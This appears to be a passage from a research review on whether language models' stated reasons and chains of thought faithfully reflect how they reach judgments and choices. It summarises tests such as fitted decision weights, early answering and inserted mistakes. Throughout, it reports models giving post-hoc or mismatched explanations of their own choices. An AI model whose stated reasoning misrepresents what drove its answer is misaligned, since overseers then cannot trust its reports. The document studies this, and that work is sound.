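*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent match to Chiang and Lee's comparison. Two models, Qwen2.5 3B and GPT-OSS-20B, graded whether answers to medical and scientific questions met a stated criterion. They gave a verdict alone, a critique and then a verdict, or a verdict and then a critique. Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate in five of eight settings. As in the older experiments, the graders were harsher when they wrote the critique first, passing fewer answers overall and fewer that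 should have failed.

Three stronger models set the answer key by majority vote, so accuracy means agreement with those models, not with people. Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained small models using the graders' verdicts as rewards, and putting the verdict first gave the best average result in 12 of 16 comparisons. They suggest that a mistaken critique can lead a weak grader to the wrong verdict.

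They also found that in seven of eight settings, critiques supported the verdicts more consistently when the verdict came first. A model that has already given its verdict can write a critique to fit it, even if the critique mentions nothing that produced the verdict, so greater consistency doesn't show greater faithfulness.

Other recent results also vary, and no single order seems best for all graders. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model agreed better with human annotations when it gave its score before its explanation. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports that in fact-checking, writing the justification first raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% and lowered Qwen3 8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures graders' self-consistency, which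 generally fell on easier items when the explanation was left out. On harder items, leaving it out also made many weaker models less consistent, but a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

### Acting, asking, or relaxing a requirement

Human grades contain mistakes and disagreements. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, avoided this by using problems for which a program can calculate the right decision. The problems involve allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching two groups of people. In each, the model must decide whether to act, ask about a missing preference, ask which goal to pursue, or propose relaxing a requirement that nothing satisfies.

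In one example, four residents rank four apartments, and the group wants to avoid any apartment that someone ranks very low. Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third, while every other apartment is somebody's last choice. If the problem leaves out whether the first resident prefers apartment 3 to apartment 1, apartment 1 wins either way, so the model should act. If it leaves out whether that resident prefers apartment 1 to apartment 2, the winner depends on the missing preference, so the model should ask.

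Li and colleagues gave three recent models the same 2,160 problems with three sets of instructions. The original instructions left some of the required content unclear. The explicit ones listed the allowed decisions and what had to accompany each, such as the exact question to ask. The third set also required evidence, such as the best apartment under each possible ranking. The table shows how often the decision was right, regardless of what accompanied it.

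| Model | Original | Explicit | Explicit, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

The share of Astra's answers that were right in both decision and content rose much more, from 51% to 97%, largely because the original instructions hadn't made clear what to include. But at least 5% of Astra's decisions and at least 8% of Claude's must also have changed between the first and last columns of the table. Astra's gain in the table can't come from fixing unreadable answers, because all of its answers were in a readable format under all three sets of instructions.

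On another 1,080 problems, Li and colleagues compared the original and explicit instructions answer by answer. Astra went from wrong to right on 142 problems and from right to wrong on 2. Claude went from wrong to right on 100 and from right to wrong on 29. Both splits are too lopsided to be noise.

Despite the overall gains, some results got worse. In the main experiment, explicit instructions made Astra better at problems with a missing preference but worse at problems about requirements, while Claude got better at problems about requirements. Adding a request for evidence improved Astra's decisions about requirements but slightly worsened Claude's. The models also diverged when they chose from four ready-made answers, one of them fully correct, instead of writing their own. Astra's accuracy rose from 94.7% to 97.6%, but Claude's fell from 90.6% to 83.4%.

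Under the original instructions, 303 of Astra's 321 errors on a larger set of 4,320 problems came from asking a question or proposing a change when it should have acted. Astra seems to have given too much weight to the mere fact that something was missing. Writing down the best apartment under each possible ranking shows whether the missing preference matters, so the list of considerations here is also the calculation that solves the problem.

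These conditions differ in what the answer must contain, not in whether the evidence comes before the decision, so asking for evidence could have changed the decisions even if the evidence came after them.

### Agreement with people and the weights behind a score

When writing reasons brings a model's scores closer to human scores or to the correct answer, it improves the scores in that respect. This doesn't show that the reasons explain the scores the model gives without them.

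Suppose people grade answers purely on factual accuracy, $x$, and length, $y$, varies independently of it, with both measured in standard deviations. Without a rationale, the model's score is $0.6x + 0.8y$, which has a correlation of 0.6 with people's grades. If the model first writes a rationale about accuracy, its score is $0.9x + 0.44y$, and the correlation is 0.9. The rationale describes the second score fairly but is badly wrong about the first, in which length counted for more than accuracy.

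If we replace $y$ with random noise, the correlations are still 0.6 and 0.9, but accuracy is the only attribute that affects either score, so the rationale describes both correctly. We can't distinguish these two cases by measuring agreement with people.

It doesn't even show how similar the two sets of scores are. If the unexplained scores correlate $r_1$ with people's and the explained scores correlate $r_2$, the correlation $r$ between the two sets can lie anywhere in the range

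$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; r_1 r_2 + \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

In Chiang and Lee's coherence ratings, the model's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.344 when it gives only a score and at 0.635 when it writes an analysis first. Given these figures, the correlation between the two sets of model scores could be anywhere from −0.51 to 0.94. A strongly negative correlation is unlikely in practice, but the correlations with human ratings don't rule it out.

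Agreement can also stay the same while the apparent influence of an attribute changes a great deal. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied the shortcut of reading a verdict from the probabilities of the first token instead of letting the model write. Three Qwen3 graders would not have started with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and forcing a reading on those pairs returned the answer shown first. This changed the measured position bias by 42 percentage points, but changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. That can happen if the affected pairs are close calls and the researcher shows each in both orders, because always picking the first answer is then right as often as guessing.

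Checking a rationale against the unexplained scores therefore takes weights estimated from those scores.

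## The attribute a model names against the weights its choices reveal

Freedman and Toni estimated such weights from models' choices and compared them with the attribute each model said mattered most. The choices involved drugs, public policies or software. In the drug theme, the model chooses which of two drugs should give patients the better outcome over five years. Each drug is low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option is better on every attribute, so every choice involves a trade-off.

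For each theme, Freedman and Toni generated 400 problems to estimate the weights and another 100 to test them. Each problem came in four versions, with the attributes in different orders and the options swapped. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 14B, each with thinking on and off. The models answered every version three times, typically in a form such as "A. Safety."

### One choice taken apart

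Freedman and Toni coded low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, and fitted the logistic model described earlier. An attribute's contribution to a particular choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options:

$$C_k = w_k\,(a_k - b_k)$$

Here is the calculation for one pair of drugs, with invented weights.

| Attribute | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
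| Efficacy | 1.2 | high | medium | +1 | +1.2 |
| Safety | 0.9 | high | low | +2 | +1.8 |
| Durability | 0.6 | low | high | −2 | −1.2 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | medium | high | −1 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to 1.4, so with a constant of zero the model picks drug A 80% of the time. Safety contributes most in favour of A, which makes it the driver, the attribute that best explains the choice. Efficacy has the largest weight, but the drugs differ less on it, so if the model picks A and names efficacy, its answer counts as a mismatch.

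Some models seem to confuse an attribute's general importance with its importance for the choice at hand. In a separate conversation, Freedman and Toni asked each model to score from 0 to 1 how decisive each difference was. If the options are equal on an attribute, it should score 0. With thinking on, both GPT-5 models and Qwen3 almost always scored such attributes 0. But GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 without thinking, and Ministral with thinking, gave them a positive score more than 87% of the time. Those scores averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for attributes on which the options differed.

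### How often the fit matched the choice and the named attribute

The fitted model matched 80.4% of the language models' choices on the test problems, while a rule that weights all four attributes equally matched 69.2%. The fitted model had little room to improve, because two answers to the same problem, across its versions and repeats, agreed only 73.3% of the time. Agreement would be about that high if one option got 84% of the answers to every problem ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 73\%$), and a rule that always gives the same answer to a problem could then match at most roughly 84% of the choices.

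The attribute the model named matched the driver 61.0% of the time, well above the 25% expected from naming one of four attributes at random. The match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without thinking on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini with thinking on policy. The models weren't naming attributes arbitrarily. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label border, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of answers.

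Part of the gap between 80.4% and 61.0% comes from the scoring. Freedman and Toni took the driver from the option that the fitted model *predicted*. If the fitted model predicts A and the language model picks B, the driver is an attribute that favours A, but the language model will normally name one that favours B. The named attribute can therefore hardly ever match in the 19.6% of choices that the fit predicted wrongly. If it never matched in those, it matched in $61.0/80.4 = 76\%$ of the choices that the fit predicted correctly. The language model then named a different attribute in about a quarter of these correctly predicted choices, well below the 39% mismatch across all choices.

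Freedman and Toni avoided this problem in a further test, in which the models chose between cybersecurity plans for a hospital. They took the driver from the option the model had actually chosen, and the attribute the model named matched it 64.4% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 56.0% for Qwen3, both without thinking. However, these plans had six attributes instead of four, so naming the right one was harder.

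### Close calls

A mismatch means little if two attributes contributed almost equally. If safety contributes 1.5 in favour of the chosen drug and efficacy contributes 1.4, the model could reasonably name either as what mattered most, and a small error in the estimated weights would reverse their order.

Freedman and Toni tested this objection by measuring the gap between the two largest contributions in favour of the option the model chose. The attribute the model named differed from the one that contributed most in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest, so close calls account for much of the disagreement.

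The remaining 11% is harder to dismiss. Freedman and Toni also fitted the choices in two less restrictive ways, and any two of the three fits gave the same driver for at least 93% of problems. The fits should disagree mostly when two attributes are nearly tied, so the choice of statistical model probably explains few of the mismatches in clear cases.

### Removing or equalising an attribute

A more direct test is to change an attribute and see whether the choice changes. Freedman and Toni did this for three combinations of model and theme, none of which used thinking. They either removed an attribute from the problem or set it to medium for both options.

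In the invented example, equalising safety removes its contribution of 1.8. This lowers the log-odds from 1.4 to −0.4 and the probability of choosing drug A from 80% to 40%. Equalising efficacy instead lowers the log-odds to 0.2 and the probability to 55%. If the model had named efficacy, it would have named an attribute that affected its choice, but less than safety did.

In 314 test cases, the model named something other than the attribute that drove its choice. The table shows how many choices changed when Freedman and Toni altered each attribute.

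| Change to the problem | Driver altered | Named attribute altered |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute removed | 186 (59.2%) | 113 (36.0%) |
| Attribute equalised | 187 (59.6%) | 96 (30.6%) |

When the fitted weights disagreed with the attribute the model named, the weights better predicted what would change the choice. Freedman and Toni estimated the weights without using any of the altered problems, so the fitting didn't guarantee this result.

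But some of these choices would have changed anyway. The unaltered problems were run only once, so we can't tell how many, or how much influence the named attribute had. This noise should affect both columns about equally, so the difference between them (73 choices with removal and 91 with equalising) is more informative than either column alone.

### Every choice came with a named attribute

Freedman and Toni estimated the weights only from answers to the prompt that also requests an attribute, as their appendix confirms, so the study has no weights for choices made without that request. The 61.0% describes how well a model's stated reason fits the choices it makes when the prompt also asks for a reason.

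The instruction to name an attribute could have changed the choice, even though the model named the attribute after giving the letter, too late for the naming itself to matter. A model told to name a single attribute may prefer an option with one outstanding advantage to an option with several small ones. One attribute would then explain these choices better than it explains the choices the model makes when asked only to choose, and 61.0% would be too high.

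With thinking on, the model deliberates after reading the instruction and before giving the letter, so the instruction has more opportunity to affect the choice. For both GPT-5 models and Qwen3, the named attribute matched the driver more often with thinking than without in all three themes. For GPT-5-nano on software, the match rose from 37% to 55%. Deliberation may have made the models better at identifying what drove their choices, or it may have led them to pick one attribute and choose by it. Freedman and Toni fitted separate weights for the two settings but do not report whether the weights changed. Ministral's match fell in all three themes, but its thinking version is a separately trained model whose choices also fitted the logistic model less well.

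The models scored each difference in conversations that contained no choice, so they were acting as outside evaluators. The attribute they scored as most decisive matched the driver 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the attribute a model named for its own choice. A model may therefore name whatever looks important in the two descriptions, without using any information about how it chose.

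That would also explain why models rarely name influences that don't sound like reasons. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had 12 models recommend one of five hotels, with each hotel's details and list position randomized. The importance the models said they gave each attribute had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.85 with its actual effect on their recommendations. The models often cited the hotel's brand, although belonging to a chain lowered a hotel's chance of being recommended by only 1.8 percentage points. They didn't mention list position, although first place was worth about $12 a night.

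Baig and colleagues report that these patterns held whether the model gave its reason before or after its choice. This is some evidence that the order makes little difference for hotels, but both versions asked for a reason, so there was again no choice-only condition. The general pattern can also hold when individual weights change.

### Weights and reports from separate conversations

Plunkett and colleagues measured weights in a choice-only condition, in which they instructed the model to respond only with A or B.

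A model asked for its weights in a separate conversation could still report plausible ones without using any information about its own choices. Most people like natural light and high ceilings, so a model that says these matter when choosing a flat will often be right. Plunkett and colleagues ruled out such guesses by giving two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, random preferences through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. They created 100 characters, such as Macbeth, who chose between flats, and Thor, who chose between refrigerators. Each character had five attributes with random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training examples showed 50 choices by each character but didn't include the weights.

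The fine-tuned models then made 50 new choices for each character. The weights estimated from these choices correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the training had worked. Plunkett and colleagues also asked for each character's weights in ten further conversations and averaged the reports. The table gives the correlations between different reports and the weights behind the fine-tuned models' choices.

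| Source of the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model fine-tuned on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model fine-tuned on choices, then on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The correlations near zero show that common sense hardly helped. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The highest correlation they cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

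A correlation of 0.54 sounds like moderately good knowledge of the weights, but a model could reach it without knowing which attributes matter most. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a report that gives only the direction of each preference, always at the same strength, has a correlation of 0.87 with them. If it gets the direction right 81% of the time, the correlation is

$$(2 \times 0.81 - 1) \times 0.87 \approx 0.54$$

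GPT-4o could therefore have been able to report that Macbeth prefers low ceilings without being able to report whether ceilings matter more to him than light. For the job offers, the directions are obvious, because more pay and a shorter commute are better, and researchers want to know how much each attribute matters relative to the others. Weights estimated from only 50 choices contain some error, which would lower the correlation even if the models' reports were perfect.

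Plunkett and colleagues also tested 100 new characters that hadn't appeared in the training, so the models had to rely on their own ideas of what each would prefer. The models' reports had correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 with the weights behind their choices, rising to 0.71 and 0.70 after training on correct reports for the original characters. This test is closer to ordinary use, but common sense may have shaped both the choices and the reports, so the correlations before this extra training don't show that the models knew their own weights.

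### Retrieving a learned fact

A model can report its weights accurately without examining how it makes its choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning may have given the models a disposition to report the right weights as a side effect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) develop this objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, where they argue that introspection has two requirements: the report must depend on internal information that isn't available from the input, and the model must represent its own processing. In their view, the random weights control well for guessing from the input but don't show that the model meets the second requirement. Training on Macbeth's choices may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model simply retrieves when asked.

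An experiment by Singh and colleagues illustrates how a self-report can be accurate without introspection. In an earlier study, models had learned to predict labels computed from their own internal activity, which looked like self-knowledge. But simple classifiers given only the input words predicted such labels at least as well. The same objection might apply to the drug problems, since the two descriptions alone may be enough to make a fair guess at which attribute drove the choice.

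A researcher who only wants to know the weights can use a retrieved fact as long as it is true. The objection matters if something in the conversation changes the weights. Suppose writing a list doubles the weight the model gives to job security. If the model wrote the list by retrieving a stored fact about its preferences, the list would give the old weight, but the model would then use the new one to choose. Singh and colleagues point out that the weights in this design are stable traits, not the computation behind a single answer. Accurate reports of such traits therefore don't show that a model would notice a change during a conversation.

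### Choices learned before accurate reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, whose internals they could examine. They trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on the characters' choices but never on reports. The table shows the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, at two points in its training.

| | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
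|---|---|---|
| Correlation of choices with the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of reports with the weights behind the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

A model can learn to act on a preference without being able to describe it. After 1,000 steps, the model chose largely according to the right weights but could barely report them. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports were negatively correlated with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain.

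They then examined whether accurate reports depend on the same parts of the model as the choices. They trained the two versions of the largest model a little further, on one new character at a time, and stored what each learned in a small set of added parameters. This produced 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in the accuracy of their reports. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the added parameters contributed to the choices and to the reports. The similarity between these two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means no similarity.

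They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of what training had added.

These results count against the idea that accurate reports come from a fact stored separately from whatever produces the choices. The choices and the reports could still both depend on retrieving the same stored fact, such as Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings. That wouldn't meet Singh and colleagues' standard for introspection, but it would be a reason to expect the report and the choice to change together.

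The evidence comes from a narrow setting. The two groups of models overlapped, so a low similarity score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are wrong. Across 100 characters within a single model, similarity correlated only weakly (0.20) with the accuracy of the reports. Atkinson and colleagues chose the largest model's training settings from 15 random combinations, partly by how accurate the reports were, so 0.83 is probably better than a typical result. When they repeated the training on Gemma 4 31B, the reports either improved with the choices or stayed inaccurate.

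A smaller check by Atkinson and colleagues matters more for the list-first condition. They trained the largest model without reasoning, then tested it with reasoning on. With reasoning on, the model's reports matched its choices fairly well throughout training, even in the early period when they had matched poorly without it. Reasoning may have made the reports more accurate, or it may have made the choices follow whatever the model wrote about the character. Either way, the reports may not describe the choices the model makes without reasoning.

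### Fitting the weights twice

Researchers could separate these explanations by estimating the weights twice, once from choice-only answers and once from list-first answers to the same pairs of options. They could then check which set of weights the list matches. None of the studies above makes this three-way comparison.

To compare a list with weights, a researcher has to turn the list into numbers, for example by asking the model to divide 100 points among pay, commute and job security before it chooses. Counting how often the list mentions each attribute would be less reliable, as the explanations about waiting for money showed. The comparison should also use each attribute's share of the total weight, because more consistent choices increase all the weights together.

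The table uses the invented weights for the two job offers. In absolute value, pay contributes 3.0 to the choice-only decision, commute 1.05 and security 1.1. Writing the list first doubles the contribution of security to 2.2.

| Attribute | Share in choice-only answers | Share in list-first answers | Points in the model's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 58% | 48% | 45 |
| Commute | 20% | 17% | 20 |
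| Job security | 21% | 35% | 35 |

This list describes the list-first choices well, but it overstates how much security counts when the model answers directly.

If the model had instead given 58 points to pay, 20 to commute and 22 to security, the list would describe its choices in the choice-only condition but not the choice it made after listing, as we would expect if it had retrieved a stored fact. If the weights had the same shares in both conditions and the list matched them, the list would be a good guide to the model's choices in either condition. A list that matched neither set of weights would be no use as an explanation, even if writing it had changed the choice.

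Existing studies have made parts of this comparison. Buchanan and Foster estimated risk aversion with and without an explanation, but they didn't check whether the explanations described either set of estimates. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) measured how much weight three Qwen models gave to a record of coin tosses when predicting the next toss. When the models answered directly, a record of 64 tosses counted as 17 to 30 tosses. After they reasoned, the same record, or a summary of it, counted as 58 to 67. The statement "I gave every toss full weight" would therefore roughly describe a model's reasoned answer but not its direct one. But a model can find the correct weight for tosses by counting them, so this result doesn't show how much a list would change the weight on job security.

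The comparison needs two further controls. Estimated weights can change for reasons unrelated to the list. Buchanan and Foster found, for example, that adding an investment that was clearly worse than another on offer could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Researchers should therefore fit the choice-only weights on two separate halves of the data, and conclude that the list had an effect only if it shifts the weights clearly more than the two halves differ. They should also fit weights to answer-first choices, because any difference between those and the choice-only weights would come from the instruction alone.

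Average weights can also hide lists that push in different directions from one run to the next, as people's reasons did when they rated faces. A researcher can allow for this by letting the weights depend on the list:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = c + \sum_k (w_k + v_k m_k)(a_k - b_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the number of points that this list gives to attribute $k$, minus the average across lists, and $v_k$ measures how closely the choice follows the list. If $v_k$ is zero for security, the model chooses the same way whether its list gives security 10 points or 60.

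A positive $v_k$ could mean that the list changed the choice, or that the model was already leaning towards the permanent contract and therefore gave security more points. The weights come only from finished answers, so to distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to find out which job the model would have chosen before it finished the list.

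## Cutting the reasoning short to see when the answer settles

A rough way to check whether an item changed the choice is to cut the list off after each item and make the model choose at once. If it already picks the permanent job before writing anything about contracts, the item about contracts can't have changed its choice. Lanham and colleagues proposed this early-answering test for chains of thought in 2023.

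### How the test works

Lanham and colleagues gave their model multiple-choice questions and had it write 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. In a follow-up message, they then asked the model for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability it gave each option.

Next, they split every chain into sentences and asked for the answer again, first with none of the chain in the conversation, then with its first sentence, then its first two, and so on. A forced answer is the answer a model gives at one of these cuts.

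At each cut, they measured how often the forced answer matched the answer after the complete chain, then plotted this share against how much of the chain the model had read. If the curve starts near 100% and stays there, the model would have given the same answer without the chain, which suggests post-hoc reasoning. If the curve stays low until the end, the last sentences changed the answer.

### A score for a list of four considerations

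Suppose a researcher tells the model to list four considerations about the two job offers and then choose, and it chooses offer B. The table shows an invented set of forced answers.

| Last item the model has read | Probability of B | Forced answer | Same as final answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | A | No |
| 1. A pays £6,000 more | 20% | A | No |
| 2. A's commute is 35 minutes longer | 40% | A | No |
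| 3. B's contract is permanent | 80% | B | Yes |
| 4. A permanent contract makes it easier to get a mortgage | 95% | B | Yes |

Lanham and colleagues summarise such results with the area over the curve, which is the area between the curve and the 100% line. For a list of $n$ items, let $d_i$ be the share of forced answers after $i$ items that differ from the final answer. If straight lines join the points on the curve, the score is

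$$\text{AOC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{d_i + d_{i+1}}{2}$$

For this list, the values of $d$ are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the score is $(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625$. If the answer never changes during a list, the score is 0. The highest possible score for four items is 0.875, when every forced answer before the last item differs from the final one. In practice, researchers average the score over many lists.

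The average combines how often the answer changes with how late it changes. It is 0.125 both when every list changes the answer at its first item and when one list in five changes it at its third item and the rest never change it. The number of choices the list changed is better measured by $d_0$, the share of forced answers that differ from the final answer when the model has read no items.

The score also depends on the number of options. A model that guesses at random until the fourth item would score about 0.44 with two options and 0.70 with five, because a random guess between two options is right more often.

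### Results from 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested the 175-billion-parameter model described earlier, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the scores for cutting the chain short and for a companion test with inserted mistakes, along with the change in accuracy when the model reasoned first.

| Task | Cut short | Mistake inserted | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
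| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| Text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.4 |
| Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
| School science, harder set | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.3 |
| School science, easier set | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

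On the three science tasks, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra, it changed more than 60% of answers but raised accuracy by only 15 points. On the logic questions, it hardly changed accuracy, yet the score from cutting the reasoning short was the second highest of the eight tasks.

Some of the effect may come from sentences that state the answer. Lanham and colleagues note that the model almost always gives its answer in the last steps of the chain, and on algebra the forced answers seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences. A list of considerations might likewise end with "so B is the better offer". A change in the choice after cutting that sentence doesn't show that any of the considerations mattered. It is better to remove any such conclusion and cut only between considerations.

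In the companion test, another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued the chain from there. This changed the answer more often than cutting did on every task, perhaps because a mistake can favour a different answer while a cut only removes support. Ranked by how often the answer changed, the tasks were in almost the same order in both tests.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chain with rows of dots, to test whether extra text helps by giving the model more computation before it answers. The dots didn't improve accuracy on any task. Unlike the equal-length restatements in the moral experiments, though, the dots didn't repeat the facts of the question. In another test, rewording the chain left accuracy about the same, so the model didn't seem to depend on particular phrases.

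To compare models of different sizes, the researchers used only $d_0$, which takes less computation to measure than the whole curve. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often as models got larger and as problems got easier. This is probably because a model needs the reasoning less when it can already answer directly.

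Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), which repeats the comparison on open models, argues that this conclusion depends on treating post-hoc reasoning as less faithful. We don't need that assumption to study elicitation effects, since $d_0$ counts changed answers whether or not the reasoning is faithful. But the finding about size concerns questions with correct answers, and a larger model may know more science without having firmer preferences about commuting.

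### Reasoning split into sub-questions

A model may rely more on its written considerations if it works each one out separately. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,200 questions with a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. In one condition, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In another, it wrote sub-questions and answered them within one conversation. In a third, it answered each sub-question in a new conversation that didn't contain the original question, then read the collected answers and chose a final answer.

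| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one conversation | Sub-questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Cut-short score (0 to 100) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Answering the sub-questions in separate conversations nearly doubled the cut-short score, so the model depended on more of the text before reaching its final answer. It also kept most of the user's suggestion out of the reasoning, because the model couldn't see the suggestion while answering. Writing sub-questions in a single conversation made the model more sensitive to mistakes but also more easily swayed by the suggestion, so sub-questions alone don't make the text more faithful.

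The same approach could help with lists of considerations. If a model assesses pay, commute and security in separate conversations, it can't adjust its assessment of one to suit an offer it already prefers because of another. The final choice would then follow the assessments more closely. It could also differ more often from the choice the model makes when asked only for a letter, because the written assessments would have more influence on it.

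### Measuring probabilities instead of answers

In the invented example, the second item doubled the probability of B from 20% to 40%, but the forced answer stayed the same. A score based on probabilities would record this. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, give one as part of a method for training models to rely on their reasoning. For a question $q$, reasoning steps $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and final answer $a$, the score for step $i$ is

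$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

The quantity $s_i$ is how much the log-probability of the final answer falls when the researcher removes step $i$ and everything after it. In the example, removing the third and fourth steps gives $s_3 = \ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.87$, and removing only the fourth gives $s_4 = \ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17$.

Since $s_3$ covers both items, subtracting $s_4$ from it leaves the change that occurred when the model read the third item. The table gives this change for each item, along with the change in log-odds, the scale used for decision weights.

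| Item | Change in log-probability of B | Change in log-odds of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay | −0.69 | −0.98 |
| 2. Commute | +0.69 | +0.98 |
| 3. Permanent contract | +0.69 | +1.79 |
| 4. Mortgage | +0.17 | +1.56 |

The commute and the permanent contract moved the log-probability by the same amount, although only the contract changed the forced answer. The mortgage seems to matter little when measured by log-probability, but nearly as much as the contract when measured by log-odds. The two scales differ here because the probability of B was already high, and its logarithm can't rise above zero. Log-odds are the better scale for comparison with decision weights.

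Swaroop and colleagues report large differences between tasks. A version of Qwen3 8B fine-tuned only for accuracy had an average score of 3.47 on school mathematics and 0.15 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. This means that removing steps typically made the final answer about 32 times less likely in mathematics, but only 1.2 times less likely on the yes-or-no questions.

Part of this gap comes from the form of the answers. Before a model has worked out a number, it may give the correct one a tiny probability, but on a yes-or-no question it would start at about 50% for each answer even with nothing to favour either. Going from 50% to certainty adds only $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The score of 0.15 is still well below this, so the model must usually have favoured its final answer from early on.

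### When answers settle in newer models

The models in the 2023 tests wrote about four sentences. Reasoning models write far more, so their answers have more chances to change. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and on GPT-OSS-20B at medium and high reasoning effort. After each sentence of reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking, followed by the opening words of an answer, so the model had to complete the answer immediately.

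In the four kinds of task, the model picked one of four options, solved a mathematics problem with a short numerical answer, wrote a search query, or selected a tool from a fixed set. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the six model settings.

| Task | Answer changed at least once | Changes per question | Reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 32–50% | 2.2–4.3 | 35–47% |
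| Numerical answer | 69–92% | 6.8–13.8 | 25–51% |
| Search query | 12–47% | 0.2–0.9 | 16–65% |
| Choice of tool | 1–13% | 0.0–0.8 | 24–53% |

Many changes lasted only a sentence or two before the model returned to its previous answer. Datta and colleagues therefore also report smoothed results, which count a new answer only if it holds for several sentences in a row. For Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions, smoothing reduced the average number of changes from 3.6 to 0.6.

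Their main result is that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Both figures appear to come from the smoothed answers. If we weight the four tasks by their number of questions, the answer changed on 31% of questions with smoothing and 37% without it.

The reported share of reasoning that comes after the last change of answer seems to be averaged only over questions on which the answer changed. Qwen3-4B never changed its choice of tool on 98% of questions. If the average counted all the reasoning on those questions as coming after the answer had settled, it would be close to 100%, but the reported share is 41%. The share for a typical question is therefore higher than the table suggests. On multiple choice, Qwen3-4B's answer never changed on 59% of questions, and on the rest 36% of the reasoning came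 after the last change. If the reasoning was about equally long in both groups, about 73% of the reasoning across all the multiple-choice questions came after the answer had settled.

However, a model whose forced answer goes from A to B and back to A ends with the choice it started with, so the share of answers that changed at least once is only an upper limit on $d_0$. Still, the early answers were less accurate than the final ones. Removing nearly all of Qwen3-4B's reasoning lowered its accuracy by about 15 points on multiple choice and 60 points on numerical answers.

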